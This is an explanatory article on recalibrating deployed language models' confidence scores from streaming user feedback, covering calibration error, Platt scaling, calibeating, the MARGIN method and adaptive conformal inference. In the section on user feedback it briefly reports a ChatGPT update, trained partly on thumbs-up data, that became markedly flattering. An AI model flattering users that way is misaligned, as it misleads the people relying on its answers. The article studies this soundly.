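# Online recalibration of deployed language models from streaming user feedback

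## Confidence scores, thresholds and the feedback stream

Deployed language models get some answers wrong, and the wrong answers usually read as fluently as the right ones. Many systems therefore give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Some also reply "I don't know" (abstention) or hand the question to a person when the score falls below a threshold. Online recalibration adjusts the scores or the threshold while the system is in use, as feedback arrives about which answers were right, without changing the model itself.

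The running example is a customer-support assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 80% of them correct. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system like it, in which human operators accept or correct each suggestion and a second model learns from those decisions when to abstain. The system automated 45% of sessions and cut average handling time by 39%.

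A system can use the probability that the model assigned to its answer as the raw score, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. It can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they support the first. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) calls this measure a consistency score. None of these scores is guaranteed to match the probability that the answer is correct.

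### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match the frequency of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers given confidence 0.8 are correct. If c is the confidence and y is correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), calibration requires P(y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that occurs. Calibration is separate from both accuracy and usefulness. As *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. If 8,000 of the support assistant's 10,000 answers are correct, it could give every answer a confidence of 0.8 and be calibrated, but the scores would not help identify the 2,000 wrong answers.

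The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n answers into confidence bins, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

One day of the assistant's answers, in three bins, might look like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
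|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 7,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.07. Mean confidence over the whole day is 0.80, equal to the accuracy, so comparing the two averages would not have revealed the miscalibration.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel inside a bin, as they do over a whole day, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that binning can therefore severely understate the true error. Small samples can instead inflate ECE. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated perfectly calibrated scores and found that chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.20 on 25 questions, compared with about 0.05 on 681. Two ECE values are comparable only if they were computed with comparable bins and sample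 sizes.

A calibrator is a function that turns the raw score into a corrected one. The best-known calibrator, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the score, ln(c / (1 − c)), by a single positive number. In tests on image and document classifiers, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling did as well as more flexible corrections or better. For the assistant, a temperature of 1.34 moves 0.95 down to 0.90, which corrects the top bin, but it also moves 0.55 to 0.54, and the middle bin needed 0.65. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's observed accuracy. It would correct all three bins but needs more labels. In Khan and Misri's data, the temperature was close to its best with 10 labelled questions per group, while histogram binning needed about 40.

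### Thresholds, abstention and prediction sets

Temperature scaling changes the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot improve the choice of which answers to hold back. That choice depends on a threshold τ: the system shows the answer if c ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. The selective risk is the fraction of shown answers that are wrong. With τ at 2/3, the assistant shows only the 7,000 answers in the top bin. Its selective risk falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but it also withholds 1,700 correct answers.

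The best value of τ depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. Suppose a wrong answer costs the support company $20, a review costs $3, and the reviewer always catches the error. Review is then worth its cost when (1 − c) × 20 > 3, which puts τ at 0.85. This calculation relies on calibrated scores. If answers scored 0.88 are right only 80% of the time, they skip review at an expected cost of $4 each, more than the $3 a review would cost.

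Khan and Misri tested a confidence gate on their model, Laya, which picks an answer from a list of options supplied by the caller. A single cut-off on the published confidences, aimed at 10% error, let through answers to 6.9% of the questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. After they refitted the confidences separately for each type of question, the gate let through 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Using the published confidences with a separate cut-off for each type did nearly as well (45.4%), so most of the gain came from treating the question types separately.

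Split conformal prediction uses past outcomes to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. In its basic form, the system returns a prediction set, a set of candidate answers meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Coverage is the fraction of rounds in which the set contains the correct answer, and α is the error rate the operator will accept.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability to each of several standard replies, and for each of ten past questions with known answers we record one minus the probability it gave to the correct reply. Sorted, the ten scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.81. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 10 and α = 0.2, the position is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth score is 0.62.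 The set for a new question then contains every reply whose probability is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, which is the conformal threshold τ on the confidence scale. If "refund" gets 0.50, "exchange" 0.41 and "warranty claim" 0.09, the set is {refund, exchange}.

If the new question comes from the same source as the ten old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven gaps left by the old scores. It therefore falls at or below the ninth-lowest score with probability 9/11, or about 0.82, which meets the 80% target. For α = 0.05, the threshold would be the eleventh-lowest score, but there are only ten, so the set has to include every reply.

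The 80% coverage is an average over possible draws of the ten questions, and the coverage from any one draw can be well above or below that. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the realised coverage by a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.115 for ten scores and 0.013 for a thousand. The guarantee also doesn't automatically apply to abstention, because coverage is measured over all questions and selective risk over only the answered ones.

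### The online protocol

In deployment the questions come one after another, in rounds t = 1, 2, …, T. Each round has the same steps:

1. A question x_t arrives.
2. The model produces an answer, with confidence c_t after any correction by the calibrator.
3. The system shows the answer if c_t ≥ τ_t and abstains otherwise. In the other version of the task it shows a prediction set.
4. A correctness label y_t may arrive. Write o_t = 1 if it does and o_t = 0 if it does not, and q_t for the probability that it does.
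5. The software updates the calibrator, or moves the threshold from τ_t to τ_{t+1}, with the error rate α as the target. A step size γ governs how far one label can move the setting.

The simplest case is full feedback, in which the correct outcome becomes known after every round, whatever the system did. Most of the theory started with this case.

### Why a setting fitted once goes wrong

An operator could skip step 5 and fit the calibrator and the threshold only once, on a thousand labelled questions. This works as long as new questions resemble those thousand and a given score still corresponds to the same chance of a correct answer. A failure of either condition is called drift.

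A change in the mix of questions can make a model over-confident overall, even if it handles each kind of question exactly as before. Khan and Misri found Laya over-confident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and under-confident by 0.05 on questions with three to five. If the support assistant had the same gaps and four in five of its questions had three to five options, with the rest having eleven or more, the gaps would nearly cancel, and mean confidence would exceed accuracy by 0.004. If a new product line brought the mix to half and half, the excess would be 0.085. At 10,000 answers a day, that is 850 more daily errors than the confidence scores imply.

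The relation between confidence and correctness can also change while the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated prediction sets for eight small models under one serving configuration and used them under another. The configurations differed only in quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits) and sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. For one deployed configuration on a multiple-choice benchmark with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment matched. When they did not match, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. At 63.9% coverage, the assistant would show 3,610 sets a day without the correct reply, instead of the 1,000 its operator had planned for.

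Some mismatches in the same study did little harm, and others produced sets that covered too much. An operator can't easily predict the direction of the effect, which is a reason to refit after every change of model or server. *SIRF* (2026), a report on a moderation model in industrial use, describes this practice, with thresholds fitted for each model under a fixed serving configuration and never transferred. Refitting after known changes doesn't address unannounced ones. Adaptive conformal inference can respond to those by moving the threshold after each error, but like all such methods it needs a supply of labels.

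### What users report

Few users deliberately label answers as correct or incorrect. They click, complain, try again or leave, and these actions are evidence of different things.

| Form of feedback | Evidence of |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, heart reactions | Satisfaction |
| Coming back the next day | Satisfaction |
| Rephrased question | Satisfaction: the answer missed the need, and may still have been true |
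| Complaint that the answer is wrong | Correctness, mixed with plain disagreement |
| Correction that supplies the right answer | Correctness, if the user knows better |
| Support agent accepts or edits a draft | Correctness in a trained person's judgement, mixed with preference |
| Code that runs or passes its tests | Correctness, as far as the tests reach |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most familiar feedback signal, but a weak one for recalibration. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports that in 383 neutral or negative comments on a public tool for questions about scientific literature, users asked for more detail more often than they reported a wrong or missing reference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI had added thumbs data to the training of a ChatGPT update that turned out markedly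 flattering, and it concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a thumbs-down is that it is wrong.

A complaint may be only weak evidence of an error, even though the user names one. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied objections in logged ChatGPT conversations. Among users who replied, 20.5% objected after the assistant had challenged their stated position, and 8.2% after it had endorsed it. Whether the assistant was right mattered less: users objected to 19% of the challenges judged correct and 24% of those judged incorrect. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, those last two rates imply that an objection raises the probability of an error from 20% to about 24%. Language models did the judging and the split by correctness was exploratory, so the exact rates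 are uncertain.

Feedback is plentiful inside conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 34 conversations from the public WildChat log and found feedback in the user's second turn in 30 of them, most of it negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to search the same log and found feedback signals in only 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. Automatic detection probably explains part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues' own detector found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand. Detectors also make false identifications. At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) saw a sentiment classifier repeatedly mistake pasted error messages for user anger, as they report in *Reading Between the Lines*.

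Paid staff give cleaner labels. In the customer-support system described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), human agents mark which draft they prefer, whether they adopted it and which facts it lacked, and a reviewer checks their annotations.

Even a perfectly truthful label falls short of full feedback in four ways:

- Labels exist only for answers that were shown: nobody checks a withheld answer, and in the setting of *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) the correct answer comes to light only if the prediction set contained it.
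- Labels come late, as when a customer finds out after a week that the refund instructions failed and the assistant has meanwhile answered 70,000 more questions.
- Labels are rare: users of Google's coding assistant, by Nam and colleagues' count, rated 0.6% of turns, which for the support assistant would be 60 labels a day.
- Users choose what to rate, and Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite their own earlier account of a deployment where raw ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate at 83%.

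## Updating a confidence score as outcomes arrive, from 1982 to now

The oldest theory of recalibration assumes that feedback arrives for every prediction and is always prompt and truthful. Its standard example is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. For the support assistant, the forecast is the confidence c_t and the outcome is the correctness label y_t.

### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

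In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid treated calibration as a basic consistency requirement for subjective probabilities. Theorists then asked whether a forecaster could guarantee calibration without assuming anything about how outcomes arise. They pose this as a game against an adversary who chooses every outcome. The guarantee is useful even if customers are not adversarial, because a method that stays calibrated against an adversary also stays calibrated under every kind of drift.

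No deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) credits the proof to Oakes (1985) and Dawid (1985). A deterministic forecast follows from the past, so the adversary can work it out in advance. The adversary then makes the answer right (outcome 1) whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and wrong (outcome 0) otherwise. Every answer with confidence 0.8, for example, turns out wrong. The gap between confidence and the frequency of right answers is at least 0.5 at every forecast value, so if each distinct forecast has its own bin, the ECE never falls below 0.5.

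In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any adversary by randomising its forecasts. The adversary may know how likely the forecaster is to pick each number, but must fix the outcome before seeing the pick. In Foster's 1999 version of the proof, the forecaster randomises only between two neighbouring values.

The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bins and forecasts only their midpoints. For each bin, it tracks the surplus of correct answers above what the bin's upper edge allows, or the shortfall below what its lower edge requires. If some bin has neither, the method forecasts that bin's midpoint. Otherwise, it finds a bin with a surplus directly below a bin with a shortfall. Such a pair must exist because the lowest bin can't have a shortfall and the highest can't have a surplus, since no frequency is below 0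 or above 1. The method then forecasts one of the two midpoints at random, each with a probability proportional to the size of the other bin's surplus or shortfall.

Suppose there are ten bins. Answers with confidence 0.75 have produced 6 more correct answers than a rate of 80% would, and answers with confidence 0.85 have produced 3 fewer, so the two bins have records of +6 and −3. The forecaster announces 0.75 with probability 1/3 and 0.85 with probability 2/3. The record of the announced bin rises by 0.2 if the next answer is right and falls by 0.8 if it is wrong. The sum of the squared records starts at 36 + 9 = 45, and its expected value after the round is 45.04 if the answer is right and 45.64 if it is wrong. The forecaster's probabilities make the large terms in the expected change cancel whichever outcome the adversary picks, so the sum never grows by more than 1 a round in expectation.

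After T rounds, then, the expected sum of squares is at most T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the m records together come to at most √(mT). Rounding to midpoints adds at most T/(2m). The cumulative calibration error, which is T times the ECE with one bin per distinct forecast, is therefore bounded in expectation:

expected error ≤ √(mT) + T/(2m)

More bins increase the first term and reduce the second. Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* that the two terms balance at about T^(1/3) bins, which gives the classical error rate of T^(2/3). For the assistant's 10,000 answers in a day, the bound with 20 bins is 447 + 250 = 697, or 0.07 per answer. Over a hundred days, with 100 bins, it is 0.015 per answer.

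### The best rates since 1998

For more than two decades, no one improved on the exponent 2/3. The only general lower bound was √T, because even when a forecaster correctly announces 0.5 for a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from half the tosses by about that much. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) raised it to T^0.54389 and also proved the first upper bound below T^(2/3), but did not specify how far below. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, proving a rate of T^0.662942288. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663.

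These advances come from a game played on a row of empty cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other writes a plus or a minus in it, but may first erase any minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell represents a small interval of probabilities, and its sign shows whether forecasts in that interval have been too high or too low. Erasing a sign corresponds to offsetting a past error. For example, if answers with confidence 0.7 have been right too often, and the next answer has only a 0.6 chance of being right, announcing 0.7 again brings the record closer to balance. The signs left at the end represent errors that the forecaster had no chance to offset. Dagan and colleagues proved that a good strategy for the second player yields a good forecaster, and Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy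 and a more efficient way to turn strategies into forecasters.

The simple scheme with bins and a coin is still the practical choice for a deployed assistant. Ignoring constants, the new exponent lowers the error by only about 5% after a million answers. The proofs by Dagan and colleagues and by Dai and Fishelson show that a good forecaster exists but give no efficient way to compute its forecasts. Zhang's forecaster runs in polynomial time, but its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, which is more than 10^14 steps for one day's 10,000 answers.

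### Calibrated and uninformative

Foster's scheme does not use the question as an input. When Gupta and Ramdas ran it on historical rain data, in the long run it forecast the average frequency of rain. For the support assistant, it would eventually give every answer a confidence near 0.8, which is again the calibrated but useless constant forecast.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the Brier score, the average of (c_t − y_t)², to separate useful forecasts from merely calibrated ones. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

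The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part K is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the frequency of correct answers at that value. The refinement part R is the average variance of the outcomes among answers with the same confidence, and it is low when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The day of answers tabulated earlier shows the difference if we treat each bin as a single confidence value:

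| Scores | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every answer | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Raw scores 0.25, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.0060 | 0.1325 | 0.1385 |
| Corrected to 0.40, 0.65, 0.90 | 0 | 0.1325 | 0.1325 |

The miscalibrated raw scores beat the perfectly calibrated constant. An operator wants the last row, which removes K and leaves R unchanged. This is easy in hindsight, when the accuracy of each group is known, but online methods have to approximate it while outcomes are still arriving.

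### Binning the model's own scores

*Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) describes a method that keeps the information in the model's raw scores. It sorts answers into bins by raw score and runs a separate copy of a randomised forecaster, such as Foster's, in each bin. Each copy uses the outcomes in its bin to choose the confidence to report. Calibration still holds against an adversary, and the Brier score is at most slightly worse than that of the raw scores.

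Binning slows learning because each copy learns only from its own bin. Gupta and Ramdas use the same binning and randomising in their hedging variant, and they bound its expected calibration error by ε/2 + 2/(ε√T) for bins of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 after the assistant's first day, which is too weak to be useful, and 0.07 after a hundred days.

Randomised confidences are also awkward when the system compares them with a threshold τ. If τ is 0.8 and the forecaster randomises between 0.75 and 0.85, chance determines whether the customer sees the answer. Foster and Hart show that deterministic forecasts can achieve continuous calibration, a weaker requirement that blends neighbouring bins instead of separating them sharply.

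Practical tools usually drop the adversary and the coin. An online histogram is histogram binning with the accuracies updated after every outcome. To follow drift, it has to discount old outcomes, and there are two common ways to do so:

- A windowed histogram counts only the most recent outcomes, for instance the last 200. If full feedback reached the assistant at an even pace, a window of 200 would turn over every half hour.
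- A decayed histogram moves its estimate a small step towards each new outcome. With a decay of 0.98, the new estimate is 0.98 times the old one plus 0.02 times the outcome, so one wrong answer lowers 0.90 to 0.882 and one right answer raises it to 0.902.

The speed of discounting affects both how much the estimate lags behind a change and how much it fluctuates. If the accuracy in the bin drops suddenly from 0.90 to 0.70, the decayed estimate falls to about 0.77 after 50 more answers. If the accuracy stays at 0.90, the estimate still fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A slower decay reduces the fluctuation but lengthens the lag, so no setting is right for both situations.

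### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling needs fewer labels than a histogram because it fits only two numbers for the whole range of scores. It takes the log-odds of the raw score, multiplies them by a slope a, adds an intercept b, and turns the result back into a probability:

p = σ(a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 leaves the score unchanged. Temperature scaling is the special case without an intercept. For the day of answers above, a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.36 turn scores of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.95 into 0.42, 0.62 and 0.90, close to the true accuracies of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.

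The online version adjusts a and b after each outcome. In its simplest form it takes one gradient step on the log loss, with learning rate η:

a ← a − η (p − y) · ln(c / (1 − c))
b ← b − η (p − y)

Suppose the slope is 1, the intercept is 0 and η = 0.1, and an answer with a raw confidence of 0.9 turns out to be wrong. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.197 and the error p − y is 0.9, so the slope falls by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.197 to 0.802 and the intercept falls to −0.09. The next answer with a raw confidence of 0.9 has corrected log-odds of 0.802 × 2.197 − 0.09 = 1.673, which is a probability of 0.84. If the first answer had been right, the corrected probability would have been 0.905. A wrong answer therefore moves the parameters nine times as far as a right one, and if answers scored 0.9 are right nine times out of ten, the steps cancel on average.

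One label also changes scores far from its own. After the wrong answer at 0.9, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.56, but a raw score of 0.3 rises to 0.32, because a smaller slope pulls every score towards the middle. In a histogram, the label would have changed only its own bin.

Gupta and Ramdas treat the problem as online logistic regression and use a faster learning rule, the online Newton step, which also takes the curvature of the loss into account. Their theorems bound the regret, defined as the total log loss minus that of the best fixed slope and intercept in hindsight. For one algorithm, AIOLI, the regret after T answers is at most 22B log(BT) for data in any order, provided raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99. B limits the size of the fixed slope and intercept used for comparison. With B = 2, the average regret per answer is at most 0.044 after the assistant's first day and 0.0006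 after a hundred days.

Low regret doesn't guarantee calibration, because even the best slope and intercept may fit badly. In one of their simulations, they trained a classifier on the first 1,000 points of a stream whose inputs gradually drifted away from the training data. Halfway through the stream, online Platt scaling helped only a little, because no slope and intercept could correct the classifier's errors. Near the end, the classifier's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and online Platt scaling reversed them by learning a negative slope.

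The model in those experiments stayed fixed while the calibrator learned. In *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning*, by Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020), the classifier also learned from the stream, so each new batch of labels could train either the classifier or the calibrator. They used a bandit algorithm, which tries both options and increasingly favours the one that has worked better. A support assistant built on a fixed language model can use every label for calibration.

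### Calibeating

Calibeating, a term coined by Foster and Hart, means beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least the forecaster's own calibration error K. The aim is to achieve the result in the last row of the table above online. Their rule replaces each forecast with the average outcome on all earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. If answers with a raw score of 0.95 have so far been right 90% of the time, the next such answer gets a score of 0.90. This amounts to an online histogram that gives old outcomes the same weight as recent ones. The rule uses raw scores only to group answers, so any other distinct labels would work equally well.

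What the theorem adds to the histogram is a guarantee for arbitrary sequences of outcomes. With N distinct forecast values, the Brier score of the corrected forecasts after t rounds exceeds the refinement part R of the originals by at most

N (ln t + 1) / t

The proof compares the running average in each group with the final average. On the i-th use of a group, using the running average instead of the final one adds at most about 1/i to the Brier loss, so the total added loss grows at most logarithmically with the number of uses. For the assistant's three groups and 10,000 answers, the bound on the added loss is 0.0031 per answer. This guarantees the corrected scores a Brier score of at most 0.1356 on the first day, compared with 0.1385 for the raw scores.

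*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the logarithmic rate is the best possible. It also shows that calibeating is equivalent in difficulty to minimising regret. If one ordinary online learner is run for each distinct forecast value, the sum of their regrets is the calibeating error. Corrected forecasts needn't be calibrated, since two groups can receive the same number at different times and for different reasons. Foster and Hart gave a randomised procedure that both calibeats and is calibrated, but at a slower rate. For binary outcomes, Chen and colleagues restore the logarithmic rate for calibeating while keeping the total squared calibration error to about √T.

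A guarantee that holds for every sequence does not ensure quick adaptation, because the benchmark is the best single correction for each group over the whole period. Suppose the top group has collected 700,000 answers over a hundred days, 90% of them right, and its accuracy then drops to 70%. After another 7,000 answers, the average over all past outcomes is still 0.898. This is consistent with the theorem, since a fixed correction chosen in hindsight would also have been close to 0.90, but a customer on day 101 gets a confidence score of about 0.90 for answers that are right only 70% of the time.

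Gupta and Ramdas reduce this problem by running online Platt scaling first and calibeating its output. Once Platt scaling has moved the affected answers from 0.90 to about 0.70, they fall into a different bin, whose past outcomes are a better guide. They call the version with running averages TOPS. A second version, HOPS, uses Foster's randomised forecaster in each bin and has the calibration bound quoted above for Kuleshov and Ermon's method, which TOPS lacks.

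The experiments used four public datasets, with random forests as the models. For the tests with drift, the data were sorted by some feature. In a bank-marketing dataset, for example, 12,000 customers were roughly sorted by age and the model was trained on the first 1,000, so later customers belonged to other age groups. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the raw model and than Platt scaling fitted once or refitted at regular intervals. Calibeating usually lowered the error further, and TOPS did best on all four datasets, with or without drift. TOPS lost very little sharpness, a measure of how well forecasts separate the outcomes.

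On the real datasets, however, refitting Platt scaling at intervals did almost as well as updating it after every outcome. It fell far behind only in the synthetic drift experiments. An operator who collects labels in daily batches may therefore lose little by refitting at intervals. The experiments also used small classifiers on tabular data, and the method that performed best was the one without a proof of calibration.

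### MARGIN

More recently, *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) studies a coordinator, a program that collects answers from several language models and chooses between them. Each model states its confidence from 0 to 100 (here divided by 100), but an answer one model gives with confidence 0.9 may be less likely to be correct than an answer another gives with 0.7. MARGIN learns a correction for each model from the outcomes of its answers.

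It divides the confidence range into three equal bands. For each model and band, it keeps two exponential averages, one of the outcomes and one of the stated confidences. Each new observation has a weight of α = 0.04, which gives the averages a memory of about 25 answers. The correction factor is their ratio:

factor = average accuracy / average stated confidence

If a model has been right 60% of the time in a band where it claimed 90%, the band's correction factor is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the model's next score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. When a band has little data, its correction depends more on a factor pooled over all the model's bands, a method called shrinkage. With n observations in the band, its own factor has a weight of n/(n + 100) and the pooled factor has the rest, so the two count equally at 100 observations.

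In MARGIN, both averages in the top band start at its midpoint, 0.833, so the factor is 1. After one wrong answer at 0.9, the same update worked above for Platt scaling, the accuracy average falls to 0.96 × 0.833 = 0.800 and the confidence average rises to 0.836. The factor is then 0.957, and the next score of 0.9 becomes 0.86, compared with 0.84 under Platt scaling.

A cautious operator might want errors to count more than successes. Armstrong proves that unequal weights bias the accuracy estimate. For the assistant, which is right 80% of the time, a weight of 0.08 after errors and 0.04 after successes would make the average settle around 0.67. In one of the experiments, weights of 0.08 after errors and 0.02 after successes raised ECE from 2.9 to 27.4. MARGIN's ECE figures are on a scale from 0 to 100, so 7 corresponds to the 0.07 in the support example.

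In the shift experiments, nine cloud-hosted models answered one set of questions, with full feedback on every usable answer, and then moved to a harder set. None of the labels came from users. Armstrong ran code against tests for programming tasks and compared answers with answer keys for general knowledge and mathematics. MARGIN and five other online methods received the same outcomes, kept what they had learned when the questions changed, and continued learning. The other methods were a sliding-window histogram, a decayed histogram, online Platt scaling, and two methods that track a model's accuracy over its last 200 answers. One of these two outputs that accuracy directly, and the other uses it to scale the model's stated confidence.

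The table shows ECE on the second set of questions. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming tasks, and BigCodeBench is a much harder collection, from which Armstrong used 144 tasks. The general-knowledge shift was from science and engineering questions in MMLU to business questions in MMLU-Pro, and the mathematics shift was from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH).

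| Method | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GSM8K to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 66.79 | 66.79 | 18.70 | 26.16 |
| MARGIN | 12.99 | 11.89 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.32 | 13.42 | 3.17 | 4.63 |
| Decayed histogram | 28.07 | 25.09 | 7.18 | 5.12 |
| Sliding-window histogram | 41.06 | 37.86 | 7.20 | 8.70 |
| Windowed accuracy, scaling | 41.44 | 38.46 | 7.37 | 8.08 |
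| Windowed accuracy, direct | 43.51 | 40.44 | 6.87 | 8.28 |

Every online method improved greatly on raw confidence. MARGIN clearly beat all five methods it was compared with in both moves to BigCodeBench, and four of them in the move to MMLU-Pro, where its difference from online Platt scaling was within the margin of error. In mathematics, it narrowly beat online Platt scaling and was not clearly different from the other four. In two further tests, which kept the old programming tasks and only made the checks stricter, MARGIN was indistinguishable from all five.

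Much of the ranking is explained by how quickly each method discounts old outcomes. Each model contributed only about 132 usable answers on BigCodeBench, fewer than the 200 the windows hold, so the windowed methods were still averaging in outcomes from the easier tasks at the end of the run. When Armstrong gave MARGIN a comparable memory by setting α to 0.005, its ECE after the shift from HumanEval rose to about 47, worse than any of the five. Setting α to 0.08 lowered the ECE to about 10, but did worse than 0.04 on HumanEval with stricter checks, where little had changed. The bands and the shrinkage, the more distinctive parts of the design, contributed little after the shift to BigCodeBench. One band did as well as three, and leaving out shrinkage made no clear difference.

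The comparison with Platt scaling is also limited because Armstrong's version applies the slope to the confidence itself instead of its log-odds. It starts by turning 0.9 into 0.71 and can't leave scores unchanged at any setting. Armstrong didn't test the form that Gupta and Ramdas use, or calibeating, and he didn't tune any of the methods. The code and data aren't public. The result is stronger evidence for quick forgetting after an abrupt change than for MARGIN over a well-tuned alternative.

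Armstrong also tested every method without prior history, on a pool of 18 models. On HumanEval and MBPP, MARGIN beat the decayed histogram and roughly tied with the other four methods. On BigCodeBench, it lost to four of the five. Its ECE was 13.04, which was 3.8 points higher than online Platt scaling's and 8 to 9 points higher than those of the three windowed methods. It still lost to those four when the pool was restricted to the nine cloud models.

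The starting value probably accounts for most of this. MARGIN starts from the stated confidence, which was off by 73 points on BigCodeBench. With a memory of 25 answers, this adds about as much error as leaving 25 answers uncorrected. Each model gave about 136 answers, and 25/136 of 73 points is 13.4, close to the 13.04 observed. A windowed average drops the stated confidence after the first outcome. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day with full feedback would get past MARGIN's initial phase within minutes, but one with 60 labels a day would need several days to do so in every band.

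In the same runs, Armstrong tested whether corrected confidences help a coordinator choose between models' answers. When one of two models was right about a BigCodeBench task and the other wrong, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time before correction and 63% after. Correction raised the share of BigCodeBench tasks on which the coordinator's chosen program passed the tests from 13.9% to 27.9%. On MBPP the share rose from 87.9% to 92.3%, and on HumanEval there was no clear change. Part of the BigCodeBench gain came from breaking ties, since raw confidence left the leading answers tied on 78.5% of tasks, but a gain of 12.8 points remained when Armstrong averaged over all ways of breaking them. These gains come from putting different models on a common scale, so an assistant that uses a single model could expect better-calibrated confidences but not better answers.

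**Feedback on the chosen model only.** In all these experiments the coordinator learned whether each model's answer was right, including the answers it didn't use. Armstrong then repeated the shifts, but after the switch only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each question received a label. MARGIN's ECE rose by 33.5 points, to 46.5, after the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, and by 29.9 points after the move from MBPP. On general knowledge and mathematics it rose by about 6. Online Platt scaling's ECE rose by 40 points after the move from HumanEval, and MARGIN still had the lowest ECE of the six methods on BigCodeBench. But the restriction removed most of the benefit of updating stale corrections, because models that the coordinator seldom picked kept their correction factors from easier tasks.

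## Adaptive conformal inference: moving the threshold after each error, since 2021

A conformal threshold fitted once keeps its guarantee only while new questions resemble the ones it was fitted on. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that removes this condition, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts a single number after each round. ACI assumes nothing about how questions and outcomes arise, but it needs full feedback.

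That number is α_t, the error level behind the prediction set in round t. Split conformal prediction uses the target α in every round. ACI starts from a level α_1, usually α itself, and then applies the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the level a little, which makes the next set smaller.

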